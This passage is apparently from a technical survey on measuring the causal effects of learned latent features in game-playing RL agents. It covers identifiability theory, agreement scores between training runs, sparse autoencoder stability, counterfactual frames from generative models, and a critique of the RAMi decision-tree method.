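The theorem assumes that the true factors are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the method observes only the frames, and that the frames may come from any generative process. But real games have structure that a model can exploit through an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. For example, a model can separate a frame into objects before encoding it.

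In practice, the inductive biases of standard methods were not enough. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

### Extra information that fixes the features

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder trained together under an assumed distribution of the features, called the *prior*. The paper's identifiable VAE (iVAE) uses a conditional prior, which depends on an additional observed variable c, such as a class label or the time. The features must be independent of each other for every value of c.

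For example, suppose both features have variance 1 when c = 1, but z₁ has variance 4 when c = 2. The covariance of the rotated features is half the difference between the two variances, (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent when c = 2, and the model's constraints rule them out. If c shifts only the means, the rotated features stay independent and the ambiguity remains. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that their result does not hold for Gaussian features when only the means change.

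In general, if there are n features and each one's distribution has k parameters that change with c, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of c that change those parameters in sufficiently different ways. Different feature values must also always produce different frames, apart from noise. The features are then determined up to linear mixing. Under mild further conditions, usually only their order and a separate transformation of each one remain undetermined.

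These conditions are hard to meet in a simple game. Liu and colleagues used the action and the reward as c, and two actions and three possible rewards give at most six combinations. Two features whose mean and variance both change need five combinations, and three such features need seven, so six is enough for only two. Their Flappy Bird model has more than two features, so any further uniqueness has to come from its other built-in assumptions, such as the separation into objects.

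**Labels.** If a researcher knows the bird's height in some frames, training can force one feature to match it. This rules out the rotated pair, in which the height depends on both features. But labelling one feature doesn't settle its effect. Suppose that

Q("down") = bird's height − gap's height.

In a model whose features are the heights of the bird and the gap, raising the bird by one unit raises Q("down") by 1. Another model might use the bird's height and the distance between the bird and the gap. In that model, raising the bird with the distance fixed also raises the gap, so Q("down") does not change. The bird's height is correctly labelled in both models, but its effect differs because different features are held fixed. The effect is therefore well defined only once the researcher has specified the other features.

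**Actions.** An action that changes z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂, so data on the consequences of actions can favour the original pair. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, use this idea. They let an agent learn, together with its features, policies that each produce one particular change φ. The reward for a policy is its *selectivity*,

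E[ log ( A(h′, h, φ) / mean of A(h′, h, φ′) over alternatives φ′ ) ],

where h and h′ are the encoded states before and after acting and A measures how closely the change from h to h′ matches φ. The reward is high when the policy produces its own change and not the others.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method in a small maze, where they added a duplicate "up" action and a diagonal one. The method learned separate features for the agent's horizontal and vertical position, assigned both "up" actions to the same feature, and didn't create a major new one for the diagonal. They report that training was unstable and often found fewer factors than they wanted. Flappy Bird would be a harder case, because the agent cannot move the pillars and a flap changes the bird's speed and height together.

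More recent work looks for guarantees that latent features can be identified. *IADD-TR* (2026), a method for agents that learn a model of their environment, comes with a proof that the latent part of the state is unique up to reordering the features and transforming each one separately, provided the combinations of state and action vary enough. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that conventional theory assumes someone has already collected the data, whereas reinforcement learning involves collecting it. A researcher could thus choose an agent's actions partly to make its features identifiable.

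### Features that cause one another

Many methods assume independent features, but the objects in a game often influence each other. In the invented Pong example, the heights of the ball (b) and the opponent's paddle (e) had a correlation of 0.9, and the agent's score was Q("up") = 2e. A model that insists on uncorrelated features could not use b and e. It could use their sum and difference, each scaled to standard deviation 1:

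s = (b + e)/1.95 and d = (b − e)/0.45, which gives Q("up") = 1.95s − 0.45d.

Both features affect Q, and neither is the ball or the paddle.

Causal representation learning methods drop the independence assumption and try to recover both the latent features and the graph of causal links between them. This usually requires data from several environments or from interventions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues that, in the linear case, one perfect intervention on each feature, which cuts it off from its usual causes, is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows much more complicated relations between features and frames if the causal mechanisms change enough between environments.

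Some of these theorems guarantee that a model recovers the correct graph but allow a learned feature to be mixed with its causes. Suppose a model recovers the ball exactly but learns e + 0.5b instead of the paddle's height e. Raising the ball by one unit while holding the mixed feature fixed lowers e by 0.5, so Q("up") falls by 1 and the agent appears to respond to the ball. If the ball is held fixed instead, the effect of the mixed feature is still 2, which is correct.

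Once the features are right, a researcher can measure the agent's own response to one feature by holding the others fixed, and needs the causal graph only to find the feature's effect through the game. Sometimes, though, a feature can't change while all the others stay fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which voltage equals current times resistance, so no one can change the voltage alone. The bird's height, the gap's height and the distance between them have the same problem. The solution is to drop one of the three and report which two remain.

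### Comparing two training runs

Researchers often check identifiability by training two encoders separately and comparing their features. The usual score is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). For two encoders with n features each, it is

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σ |corr(zᵢ, z′π(i))|,

where each pairing matches every feature of one encoder to a different feature of the other, and the correlations are taken over the same frames. It equals 1 if the encoders differ only in the order, sign and linear scale of their features. (A version based on ranks also ignores curves that always rise or always fall.)

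Khemakhem and colleagues used the MCC to compare learned features with true ones in simulated data. iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants scored much lower. Liu and colleagues didn't know the true features of their games, so they compared pairs of trained encoders.

Two sets of features can have a fairly high MCC even when their effects differ greatly. The original and rotated features above have an MCC of 0.71, although a 45-degree rotation mixes them as much as possible. With an MCC of 0.95, the features could still be rotated by about 18 degrees, which would give z₂ an apparent effect of 0.31 on Q instead of zero.

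High agreement also doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding uncorrelated directions of greatest variation, would return the sum and difference of the Pong heights in every run. Two runs would have an MCC of 1, but neither would separate the ball from the paddle. Agreement shows that the training procedure produces the same answer each time, which may reflect biases built into the procedure.

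Joshi and colleagues identify further ways the score misleads. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the MCC reached 0.97 for features that were still mixed. With too few samples, even random features score well. Their MCC is on the order of √(2 log m / n) for m features and n samples, or about 0.43 for 10,000 features and 100 samples.

Low agreement is easier to interpret. If two runs fit the data equally well but produce different features, at least one has not found the true features. An effect reported for "feature 3" then applies only to the run it came from.

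### How far sparse autoencoders agree

Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement most thoroughly for sparse autoencoders. The results below come from language models, so the percentages may not apply to game-playing agents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of a single feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) By this measure, the SAEs shared 42% of their features on the small model Pythia 160M and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs also had more features.

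Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Position*. They applied the MCC to the decoder vectors, using cosine similarity instead of correlation, and got 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries for each input. The two results are compatible, since the average similarity can be 0.80 even if many features have no close match. The models and training settings also differed.

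For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share but did not eliminate it. Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

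The unstable features resemble the rotated Gaussians. Each one rarely recurred across runs, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace of the activations in every run. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 true features in a two-dimensional subspace, and SAEs found the subspace but not the individual features. For such features, removing the whole subspace has a better-defined effect than removing any one direction, because that effect doesn't depend on how a particular SAE divides the subspace.

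Even when SAEs agree on directions, a feature's effect may not be well defined. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can have identical decoders and equally good reconstructions but switch on different features for the same input. For example, if a decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), an SAE can build the activation (1, 1) from the first two directions or from the third alone. Removing the first direction changes the activation only in the first case. Song and colleagues' uniqueness argument rules this out by assuming that no two codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same activations.

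### Independent, unconfounded and nameable

A feature can have any one of these properties without the other two: statistical independence, absence of confounding, and correspondence to something a person can name.

Liu and colleagues argue that independent latent variables have no confounder between them, observed or not. This is right for a pair of features, because a common cause would make them vary together unless its influences cancel exactly. But attributing a change in the action value to a feature requires that nothing confounds the feature and the *action value*. If an encoder records the bird's distance from the pillar but not its speed, the speed can still influence both the distance and Q, even if the recorded features are independent of each other. Conversely, the ball and paddle in Pong are strongly correlated, but a researcher who sets one of them directly in the agent's input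 can measure its effect without confounding.

A model's learned features may also be dependent even though the model assumes they are independent. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, most methods made the randomly sampled features uncorrelated, but the average values that researchers normally use as the representation were still correlated.

A convincing description is weak evidence that a feature is well defined. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable across seeds, but their automatically generated descriptions could still score highly. Paulo and Belrose likewise found interpretable features that appeared in only one of their SAEs. Stability across seeds and interpretability therefore need separate tests.

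## Changing a feature in the input with a generative model

After choosing which feature to vary and which to hold fixed, a researcher can measure the effect most directly by showing the unchanged agent a frame in which only the varied feature differs. The recordings may contain no such frame, so the researcher has to create one with a generative model. A generative model, such as the decoder of a VAE, is a network that produces new images resembling its training images.

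### From a recorded frame to an effect

The procedure for one latent feature zⱼ has six steps.

1. Encode a recorded state s as a list of latent values z.
2. Copy the list and set zⱼ to the chosen value v, leaving every other entry alone.
3. Decode the changed list into a new frame, and decode the unchanged list as well.
4. Run the agent on both decoded frames and record its action values.
5. Subtract the values for the unchanged list from those for the changed one.
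6. Repeat this for many recorded states and average the differences.

If g is the decoder, the estimated effect on action a is

mean over states s of [ Q(g(z with zⱼ = v), a) − Q(g(z), a) ].

This compares v with the value the feature already had in each frame. Comparing two fixed values requires decoding the list once with each.

When an agent sees several frames at a time, the edit has to shift the bird in all of them. If the model moves the bird up by 5 pixels in only the latest frame, the bird also seems to have jumped, and the agent may respond to the apparent speed.

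### Why the baseline is the reconstructed frame

A decoder never redraws a frame perfectly, and the agent may respond to the imperfections. Comparing the edited frame with the original recording could therefore mix that response with the effect of the edit. Here is an invented example.

| Frame shown to the agent | Q("up") | Q("down") |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Reconstruction, nothing changed | 4.4 | 4.5 |
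| Reconstruction with the feature changed | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Measured from the reconstruction, the change lowers Q("up") by 0.1 and raises Q("down") by 0.2. Measured from the original, it lowers them by 0.7 and 0.1, so the effect on "down" even has the wrong sign. Writing ŝ for the reconstruction and ŝ′ for the edited frame, the comparison with the original splits into two parts:

Q(ŝ′, a) − Q(s, a) = [Q(ŝ′, a) − Q(ŝ, a)] + [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a)].

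The second bracket is the reconstruction error, which is unrelated to the feature. With the original as the baseline, a feature the agent ignores would still appear to lower Q("up") by 0.6. Averaging over states removes this bias only if the errors cancel.

The error can be severe for game-playing agents. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) let trained agents play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

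| Game | Real frames | Ordinary VAE | VAE trained with the agent's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

An ordinary VAE tends to blur away small objects, such as the ball in Pong, because they contribute little to the training error. The agents in this study received frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all. If the ball covers four of them, erasing it adds only as much squared error as making every pixel in the frame wrong by 2.4% of the full brightness range.

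Rupprecht and colleagues changed the training to give more weight to errors in pixels that strongly influenced the agent's output. This change alone raised the Pong score to 4. They also added a penalty on the squared difference between the agent's outputs for the real frame and for its reconstruction. For a DQN these outputs are the action values, so the penalty acts directly on the second bracket above. Together the two changes restored the full score in Pong, but the Q*bert agent still earned less than half its normal score.

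The penalty applies only to reconstructions, so it doesn't constrain edited frames. A decoder could also keep the penalty low by adding faint pixel patterns that move the action values in the right direction but mean nothing to a person. Using the reconstruction as the baseline doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the decoder drops the ball from both the reconstruction and the edited frame, the subtraction is fair, but it measures how the agent responds to the paddle when there is no ball.

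### How close the estimates came for image classifiers

The best test of this procedure against known effects comes from earlier work on classifiers. Goyal and colleagues estimated their Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) with a conditional VAE, whose decoder takes the concept and the image's class as inputs separate from the latent vector. They set the concept by changing only that input, so the model needs training images labelled with the concept.

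They planted confounding in four kinds of image by making the concept more common in one class than in another:

- **Bars:** these are the horizontal and vertical bars described earlier, with colour as the concept.
- **Digits:** the class is a handwritten digit and the concept is its colour, with 13 possible values.
- **Rooms:** the classes are bathrooms and showers, and the concept is an object pasted into the picture.
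- **Faces:** the classes are men and women, and the concept is blonde hair.

For the first three, the researchers controlled how the images were made. They could recolour a bar or leave out the pasted object, run the classifier on both versions, and calculate the true effect. They couldn't do that with photographs of faces, so they approximated the true effect using edits by StarGAN, a stronger image-editing network.

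They tried two estimators. *Dec-CaCE* draws a random latent list, decodes it once with each value of the concept, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two decoded images. *EncDec-CaCE* encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept flipped, and compares the classifier's output for the decoded image with its output for the original. The table compares both estimators with TCAV and with the difference in average output between images with and without the concept, neither of which involves an intervention. The percentages show the share of each class that had the concept.

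| Images | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Difference in averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits, strongest colour bias | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
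| Faces, 99% and 1% | 0.52 (StarGAN) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Dec-CaCE came within about 0.06 of the true effect wherever that effect was known. The difference in averages was too high every time. TCAV scores are not changes in the classifier's output, so their size is hard to compare with the other estimates, but a score of 0.76 is clearly misleading for a colour that the classifier ignored.

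EncDec-CaCE found only about half of the effect in the strongly biased bars and rooms. In another set of bars, where 99% of one class and 50% of the other were red, it estimated an effect of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. Its use of the original image as the baseline might explain this, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The encoder may also have stored the colour in the latent list, in which case flipping the concept would not fully recolour the bar. EncDec-CaCE looks best on the faces, but the StarGAN figure there also compares an edited image with the original, so both estimates share any bias from using that baseline.

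Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for when the true effect is unknown. The first is to estimate the effect of something that must matter, such as the class label. On the digits, this gave 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second is to estimate the effect of a meaningless, randomly assigned label, which gave 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but passing both doesn't prove them right. Both are easy to apply to agents. In Flappy Bird, moving the bird from above the gap to below it should change the action values a great deal, while a random label should have little effect.

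These results date from 2019 and come from small, labelled image sets. None of the agent studies below repeats the test with action values.

### Searching for a change that flips the action

Most work on agents has instead used generative models to find a *counterfactual state*, which is a frame as similar as possible to the original in which the agent would choose another action. Such a frame shows what would have to be different for the agent to go down, for example. The average effect of a named feature is a separate question, and answering one doesn't answer the other.

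Suppose an agent's preference for "up", Q("up") − Q("down"), equals 3x + y, where x is the height of the gap above the bird and y is the bird's falling speed. A counterfactual state makes the smallest change that removes this preference. In a frame where the preference is 0.6, that change lowers x by 0.18 and y by 0.06. Where the preference is 6, the changes are ten times as large. The effects of x and y on the preference are 3 and 1 per unit in both frames, but the counterfactual states change both features at once, by amounts that depend on the size of the preference. They would never change a feature that lowers both action values by 2, because it doesn't affect the preference.

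*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first such method for agents that play Atari games from the screen. The method trains an encoder to describe a frame without revealing which action the agent prefers. To do this, it trains a second network to predict the agent's action probabilities from the description, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. A generator then redraws the frame from the description and the action probabilities. To explain a decision, the method searches near the agent's activations for a point where the agent would prefer the alternative action, and gives the generator the probabilities at that point.

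The generator learns from recordings which frames occur with which action probabilities, so the frames it generates can reflect correlation rather than causation. Its training doesn't require the agent to choose the new action when shown the new frame.

Thirty participants rated images from Space Invaders on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Counterfactual states averaged 4.00, real frames 4.97, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. In a second study, counterfactual states helped participants identify which of two agents was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship. After watching videos of both agents, 17 of 30 people (57%) chose correctly, and after seeing counterfactual states 27 did (90%). None of them could name the fault beforehand, and 60% could afterwards. A comparison group of 30 instead saw the most similar real frames in which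 the agent had acted differently, taken from 25 million recorded frames. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. The most similar real frame was often quite different, and could show extra aliens or a restarted game.

The participants could find the fault because the generator never moved the ship for the agent that couldn't see it. That is useful evidence about which objects matter, but it doesn't measure how much an action value depends on the ship's position.

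*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler method. It sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose and trains StarGAN to translate frames from one group into another. StarGAN is trained to produce frames that look real, resemble the target group, and can be translated back into the originals.

Huber and colleagues also ran the agents on the generated frames. The agents chose the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the method of Olson and colleagues. These agents normally see the last four frames, but in this test they saw four copies of the generated one. This removes all motion from the scene, which may account for some of the changes in action.

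In their user study, people looked at three Pacman agents that had learned from different rewards and picked the objects that mattered most to each, for up to three points. The average score was 0.80 without counterfactual states (30 participants), 1.18 with the older method's states (28) and 1.65 with the new method's (23). But the groups did equally well at choosing which agent should play for them to score points in the game or to survive. On a five-point scale of satisfaction during the first task, the group without counterfactual states averaged 3.77, the group with the older method's states averaged 3.20, and the group with the new method's states was no more satisfied than the group without any. Some participants complained of visible flaws in the images.

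### Diffusion models and edits by instruction

Later work improves how the input is edited more than how the effect is measured. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) calculates a saliency map over the whole sequence of frames the agent has seen and steers the generative model's changes towards the salient regions. This accounts for the agent's memory of past frames, but the edit can only be as good as the map. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as still limited to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

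Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, produce an image by removing noise step by step. *Look Back* (2026) trains one on Chrome Dino, a browser game about a running dinosaur, and uses it to predict what would have happened after a different action, with the same random events as in the original game. However, this method intervenes on the action and leaves the features of the state unchanged. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that also compare an agent's course of play with one in which some actions differ.

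The recent methods most similar to the encode-and-decode procedure were developed for driving systems, which output a planned path instead of action values, so the effect is a change in the path. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) describe each change in words, such as turning a green light red, and a diffusion-based editor alters the camera image. They then rerun the unchanged planner with the same route and motion history. From 1,000 scenes they obtained 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red and 145 with an added pedestrian. In one scene, the red light changed the plan from driving ahead to a full stop.

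An instruction names the feature to change, so there is no need to work out what, say, latent feature 3 represents, but the edit may also change other parts of the image. When asked to add a stop sign, the editing model once warped the scene and deleted parked cars, and Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits may confound the attribution. They also list as failures edits that visibly change the image but hardly affect the planned path. An estimate of the average effect has to include these cases, because they can show that the planner ignores a stop sign, and leaving them out would inflate the average.

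Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, checked their edits more thoroughly. They removed pedestrians from real camera frames, filled the holes with an inpainting network, and gave the edited frames to six driving systems. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones. To measure the effect of inpainting itself, they pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. These patches accounted for at most 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. This sham edit serves the same purpose as the reconstructed baseline when the model alters only part of a frame.

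Yang and colleagues also relit each scene to look like night, which shouldn't change the correct plan. In 246 scenes, removing the pedestrian changed the plan more than relighting did in only 4% to 23% of cases, depending on the system. Many of the cars in these scenes were standing still, so they often had no need to react. The researchers therefore told the systems that the car was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made with the pedestrian removed would then have come within a metre of the pedestrian's position. With the pedestrian present, the plan included a real avoiding movement in 15 of those cases.

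At the recorded speeds, one system, SimLingo, moved its plan towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. Measuring only how far the plan moved, and not in which direction, would have made all 45 changes look like attention to pedestrians.

### When the decoder changes more than the feature

A decoder trained on recordings in which features vary together may also change them together when only one is meant to change. In the invented Pong example, the agent scores "up" as 2e, where e is the height of the opponent's paddle, and ignores the ball. Suppose that raising the ball's latent value by one unit makes the decoder raise the paddle by 0.9 too, as in most training frames. The procedure then gives an effect of 1.8 for the ball, the same as the regression on recorded play gives. The decoder has reintroduced the confounding, even though every step was an intervention. Using a reconstructed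 baseline doesn't remove the error, because the paddle moves only in the edited frame. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their VAE, which might generate cars when it is supposed to generate bicycles.

Researchers can look for such side effects by measuring the other features in the edited frames. The easiest way is to encode the frame again, but the encoder may fail on the same features as the decoder. A separate detector is safer, and in a simple game this can often be a short program that locates the paddle by its colour.

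Sometimes the decoder adds an object instead of moving it. In the submarine game Seaquest, one counterfactual state from Olson and colleagues contained two player submarines, which never occurs in the game. To preserve small objects, they ignored pixel errors below a threshold so that the easy background would not dominate the training. That kept the bullets in Space Invaders, but it can't ensure that each object appears exactly once.

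The size of the edit also affects the result. If the edit is very small, the difference in Q may be no larger than the differences caused by irregularities in the decoder. If it is very large, the decoder has to generate a frame from feature values that were rare in its training data. For a latent feature with a Gaussian distribution, only about 0.3% of frames lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. It is better to set the feature to several values within the recorded range and report the whole curve of Q.

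Counterfactual methods have no such scale, and their training settings affect how much the input changes. In Olson and colleagues' method, a setting λ controls how strongly the encoder hides the agent's action. Low values produce small changes, and very high ones produce unrealistic frames. They set λ to 50 for most agents but to 100 for the one that couldn't see its ship, to make the changes visible. We therefore can't fairly judge how sensitive each of the two agents is by how much its pictures change. With a named feature, one can avoid this problem by measuring how many pixels the bird has moved in the decoded frames and reporting the effect for that distance.

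## Surrogate models fitted to the agent's behaviour

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a decision tree, fitted to imitate an agent. Editing frames with a generative model measures one effect at a time, and every new question requires running the agent again. A small tree fitted to the agent's scores could instead show at a glance which features matter and in which situations. However, researchers usually fit surrogates to recorded play, where features vary together, so a surrogate may reproduce the agent's scores using features that don't affect them.

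Liu and colleagues' RAMi (Represent And Mimic) framework is the most direct attempt to get the causal effects of latent features from a surrogate. The Flappy Bird features and the tree rule in earlier sections come from this work.

### How RAMi builds its tree

RAMi consists of an encoder, IMONet (Identifiable Multi-Object Network), which turns frames into features, and a search that builds a tree from those features. In IMONet, an attention network first divides the frame into three masks, which in Flappy Bird cover the background, the pillars and the bird. A conditional VAE then encodes each masked part as 16 numbers, giving 48 latent features per frame. The encoder and the tree also receive the action the agent took and the reward that followed.

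The tree predicts advantages. The Flappy Bird agent is a DQN, so its advantages can be calculated directly as Q(s, a) − V(s). The agents for the other two games, the Atari shooting games Space Invaders and Assault, learned with A3C, a method that trains a policy and a state value V but no action values. For agents like these, Liu and colleagues define the advantage as

r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward the game returned and s′ is the next state.

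A good tree should say a lot about the advantages while using little detail about the frames. Liu and colleagues express this with the *information bottleneck*, which maximises

I(tree; advantages) − λ · I(tree; inputs).

I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets the price of detail. They derive a lower bound on this objective that separates into one part for training the encoder and another for building the tree. The search scores each candidate tree by

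−log( Σ (nᵢ/N) · σᵢ² ) − λ · length(tree).

Here nᵢ is the number of recorded steps in leaf i, N is the total number of steps, and σᵢ² is the variance of the advantages within the leaf. The length is the number of bits needed to encode the tree's shape, about 2 bits per leaf.

Suppose four recorded steps have advantages of 0.3, 0.2, 0 and −0.1. With no splits, the tree has a single leaf that predicts the mean, 0.1, with a variance of 0.025. Suppose also that the bird is close to the upper pillar in the first two steps and far from it in the others. Splitting on distance gives one leaf that predicts 0.25 and another that predicts −0.05, each with a variance of 0.0025. This tenfold drop in variance raises the score by log₂ 10, or 3.3, less a penalty of about 2λ for the extra leaf. Separating the first two steps as well would halve the remaining variance, which would raise the score by only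 1, less about the same penalty.

CART, the standard algorithm for building trees, always picks the split that reduces the variance most at that moment. It can therefore miss a split that only becomes useful after a later one. RAMi uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from programs that play Go. Each trial extends the tree by choosing the splits with the highest value of

average score so far + c · √( log(trials) / (visits + 1) ).

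The second term favours splits the search has rarely visited. The search then scores the resulting tree and updates the average of every split on the way to it. After 200 trials, it makes the most visited split permanent and starts again from there. This takes longer per split than CART does.

### How small and how accurate the tree is

Liu and colleagues recorded 50,000 steps in each game, used 80% of them to fit the trees, and kept 10% for the final test. The table shows the number of leaves and the variance reduction, which is how much of the variance in the advantages the splits remove.

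| Features and tree builder | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, CART | 0.0851, 1,007 leaves | 0.0496, 705 leaves | 0.0479, 642 leaves |
| IMONet, CART | 0.0823, 204 leaves | 0.0521, 375 leaves | 0.0567, 315 leaves |
| Ordinary VAE, Monte Carlo search | 0.0783, 61 leaves | 0.0482, 85 leaves | 0.0658, 85 leaves |
| IMONet, Monte Carlo search (RAMi) | 0.0853, 62 leaves | 0.0537, 76 leaves | 0.0753, 83 leaves |

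In Flappy Bird, RAMi matched the variance reduction of the ordinary pixel tree with about a sixteenth of the leaves. Replacing pixels with IMONet's features reduced the tree from 1,007 leaves to 204, and replacing CART with the search reduced it further to 62. The search produced an equally small tree from an ordinary VAE's features, but that tree was less accurate.

The latent features also lose some information. The highest variance reduction in Flappy Bird was 0.0959, from a pixel tree with 1,144 leaves. Liu and colleagues suggest that some latent features may not distinguish states that the agent scores differently.

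Liu and colleagues interviewed twelve practitioners. Ten preferred the RAMi tree to a saliency map and a pixel tree, and the other two preferred the saliency map. This suggests that the RAMi tree is easy to read, but the participants could not judge whether it described the agent accurately.

### The published intervention

One rule in the Flappy Bird tree predicts an advantage of 0.23 when the action is "down", Z₃,₁ is at least 0.12 and Z₃,₄ is at least 0.71. Z₃,₁ is the first of the bird's 16 numbers and controls its vertical distance from a pillar.

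Liu and colleagues interpret such rules as they would *causal decision trees*, an earlier method in which each split represents a causal relationship within the context set by the splits above it. On this reading, Z₃,₄ has a causal effect on the advantage among frames where the action is "down" and Z₃,₁ is at least 0.12.

To ask what would happen if the distance were different, they calculate the result of do(Z₃,₁ = 0) in three steps:

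1. They set Z₃,₁ to 0 in every latent list.
2. The decoder draws the corresponding frames and the agent scores them.
3. The tree makes its predictions with the same splits as before, except that they remove every split on Z₃,₁.

The prediction falls by 0.12, from 0.23 to 0.11. The agent scores edited frames in the second step, so this is more than a comparison of recordings. But the drop does not isolate the effect of distance, for two reasons.

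The 0.23 figure comes from a tree fitted to recorded frames, whereas the new prediction uses decoded frames. The drop may therefore include reconstruction error, as in any comparison between an edited frame and an original.

Removing the splits on Z₃,₁ also changes which frames the tree groups together. Suppose the agent ignores the distance and the decoder is perfect. The frames with Z₃,₁ of at least 0.12 have a mean advantage of 0.23, and an equal number of frames below 0.12 have a mean of −0.01 because the bird is moving differently in them. Without the split, the tree puts both groups in one leaf and predicts their average, 0.11. The prediction for the first group falls by 0.12 even though the distance has no effect on the agent.

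A safer calculation would use the tree only to choose the frames. The researcher would take the frames that reach a given leaf, decode each one with and without the change, and average the difference in the agent's advantages over those same frames.

The tree's root mean squared error in Flappy Bird was 0.134, slightly more than the drop of 0.12. An average over many frames can be much more accurate than a single prediction, but Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for 0.23 or 0.11.

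### Why a difference between leaves is not an effect

The rest of RAMi's causal reading depends on comparing leaves, each of which is a group of recorded states. The difference between two leaves shows how the agent's advantages differ between those groups, but the groups may also differ in ways that don't appear in the tree.

Suppose an agent gives "down" an advantage of 0.3 when the bird is rising and 0 otherwise, regardless of the bird's distance to the upper pillar. The bird is rising in 80% of the frames where it is close to the pillar and in 20% of the others. If the encoder has recorded the distance but not the speed, the tree can split only on distance. Its leaves will predict 0.24 and 0.06, a difference of 0.18, although the true effect of distance is zero.

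If speed were among the features, the tree could adjust for it by splitting on it first, and the difference between near and far frames would then disappear. However, the length penalty can discourage this adjustment. When two features vary closely together, splitting on the second one improves the fit very little but adds the same penalty as any other split, so the search tends to omit that split.

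Liu and colleagues rely on the latent features being independent, but this doesn't rule out a confounder of a feature and the advantage (see the section on well-defined effects). RAMi's features may also be correlated in the recordings because, under the model's prior, they are independent only among steps with the same action and reward. For example, suppose the agent goes up and down equally often, and two features both average 1 when it goes up and −1 when it goes down. If each feature also varies independently around its average with a variance of 1, the two satisfy the prior exactly but have a correlation of 0.5 over the whole recording.

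The encoded features may also depart from the prior, as they did in Locatello and colleagues' experiments. A researcher can check for this by calculating the correlations between the features over the recorded steps.

The encoder receives the reward, which the game returns only after the agent has acted, so a latent feature can contain information that the agent didn't have when it scored the state. The tree also receives the reward directly, so it can split on the outcome of the action instead of on what the agent saw.

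This is a serious problem for the two A3C agents, because their advantage r + V(s′) − V(s) contains the same reward. Suppose V(s) is 5.2 in some frame of Assault. If the agent's shot hits, the reward is 1 and V(s′) is 5.0, so the advantage is 0.8. If it misses, the reward is 0 and V(s′) is 5.1, so the advantage is −0.1. The agent may have seen the same frame and chosen the same action both times. A tree that splits on the reward predicts both advantages well, but the relation it uses is built into the formula. The pixel trees received states and actions but not the reward, so some of RAMi's lead in Space Invaders and Assault may come from this input.

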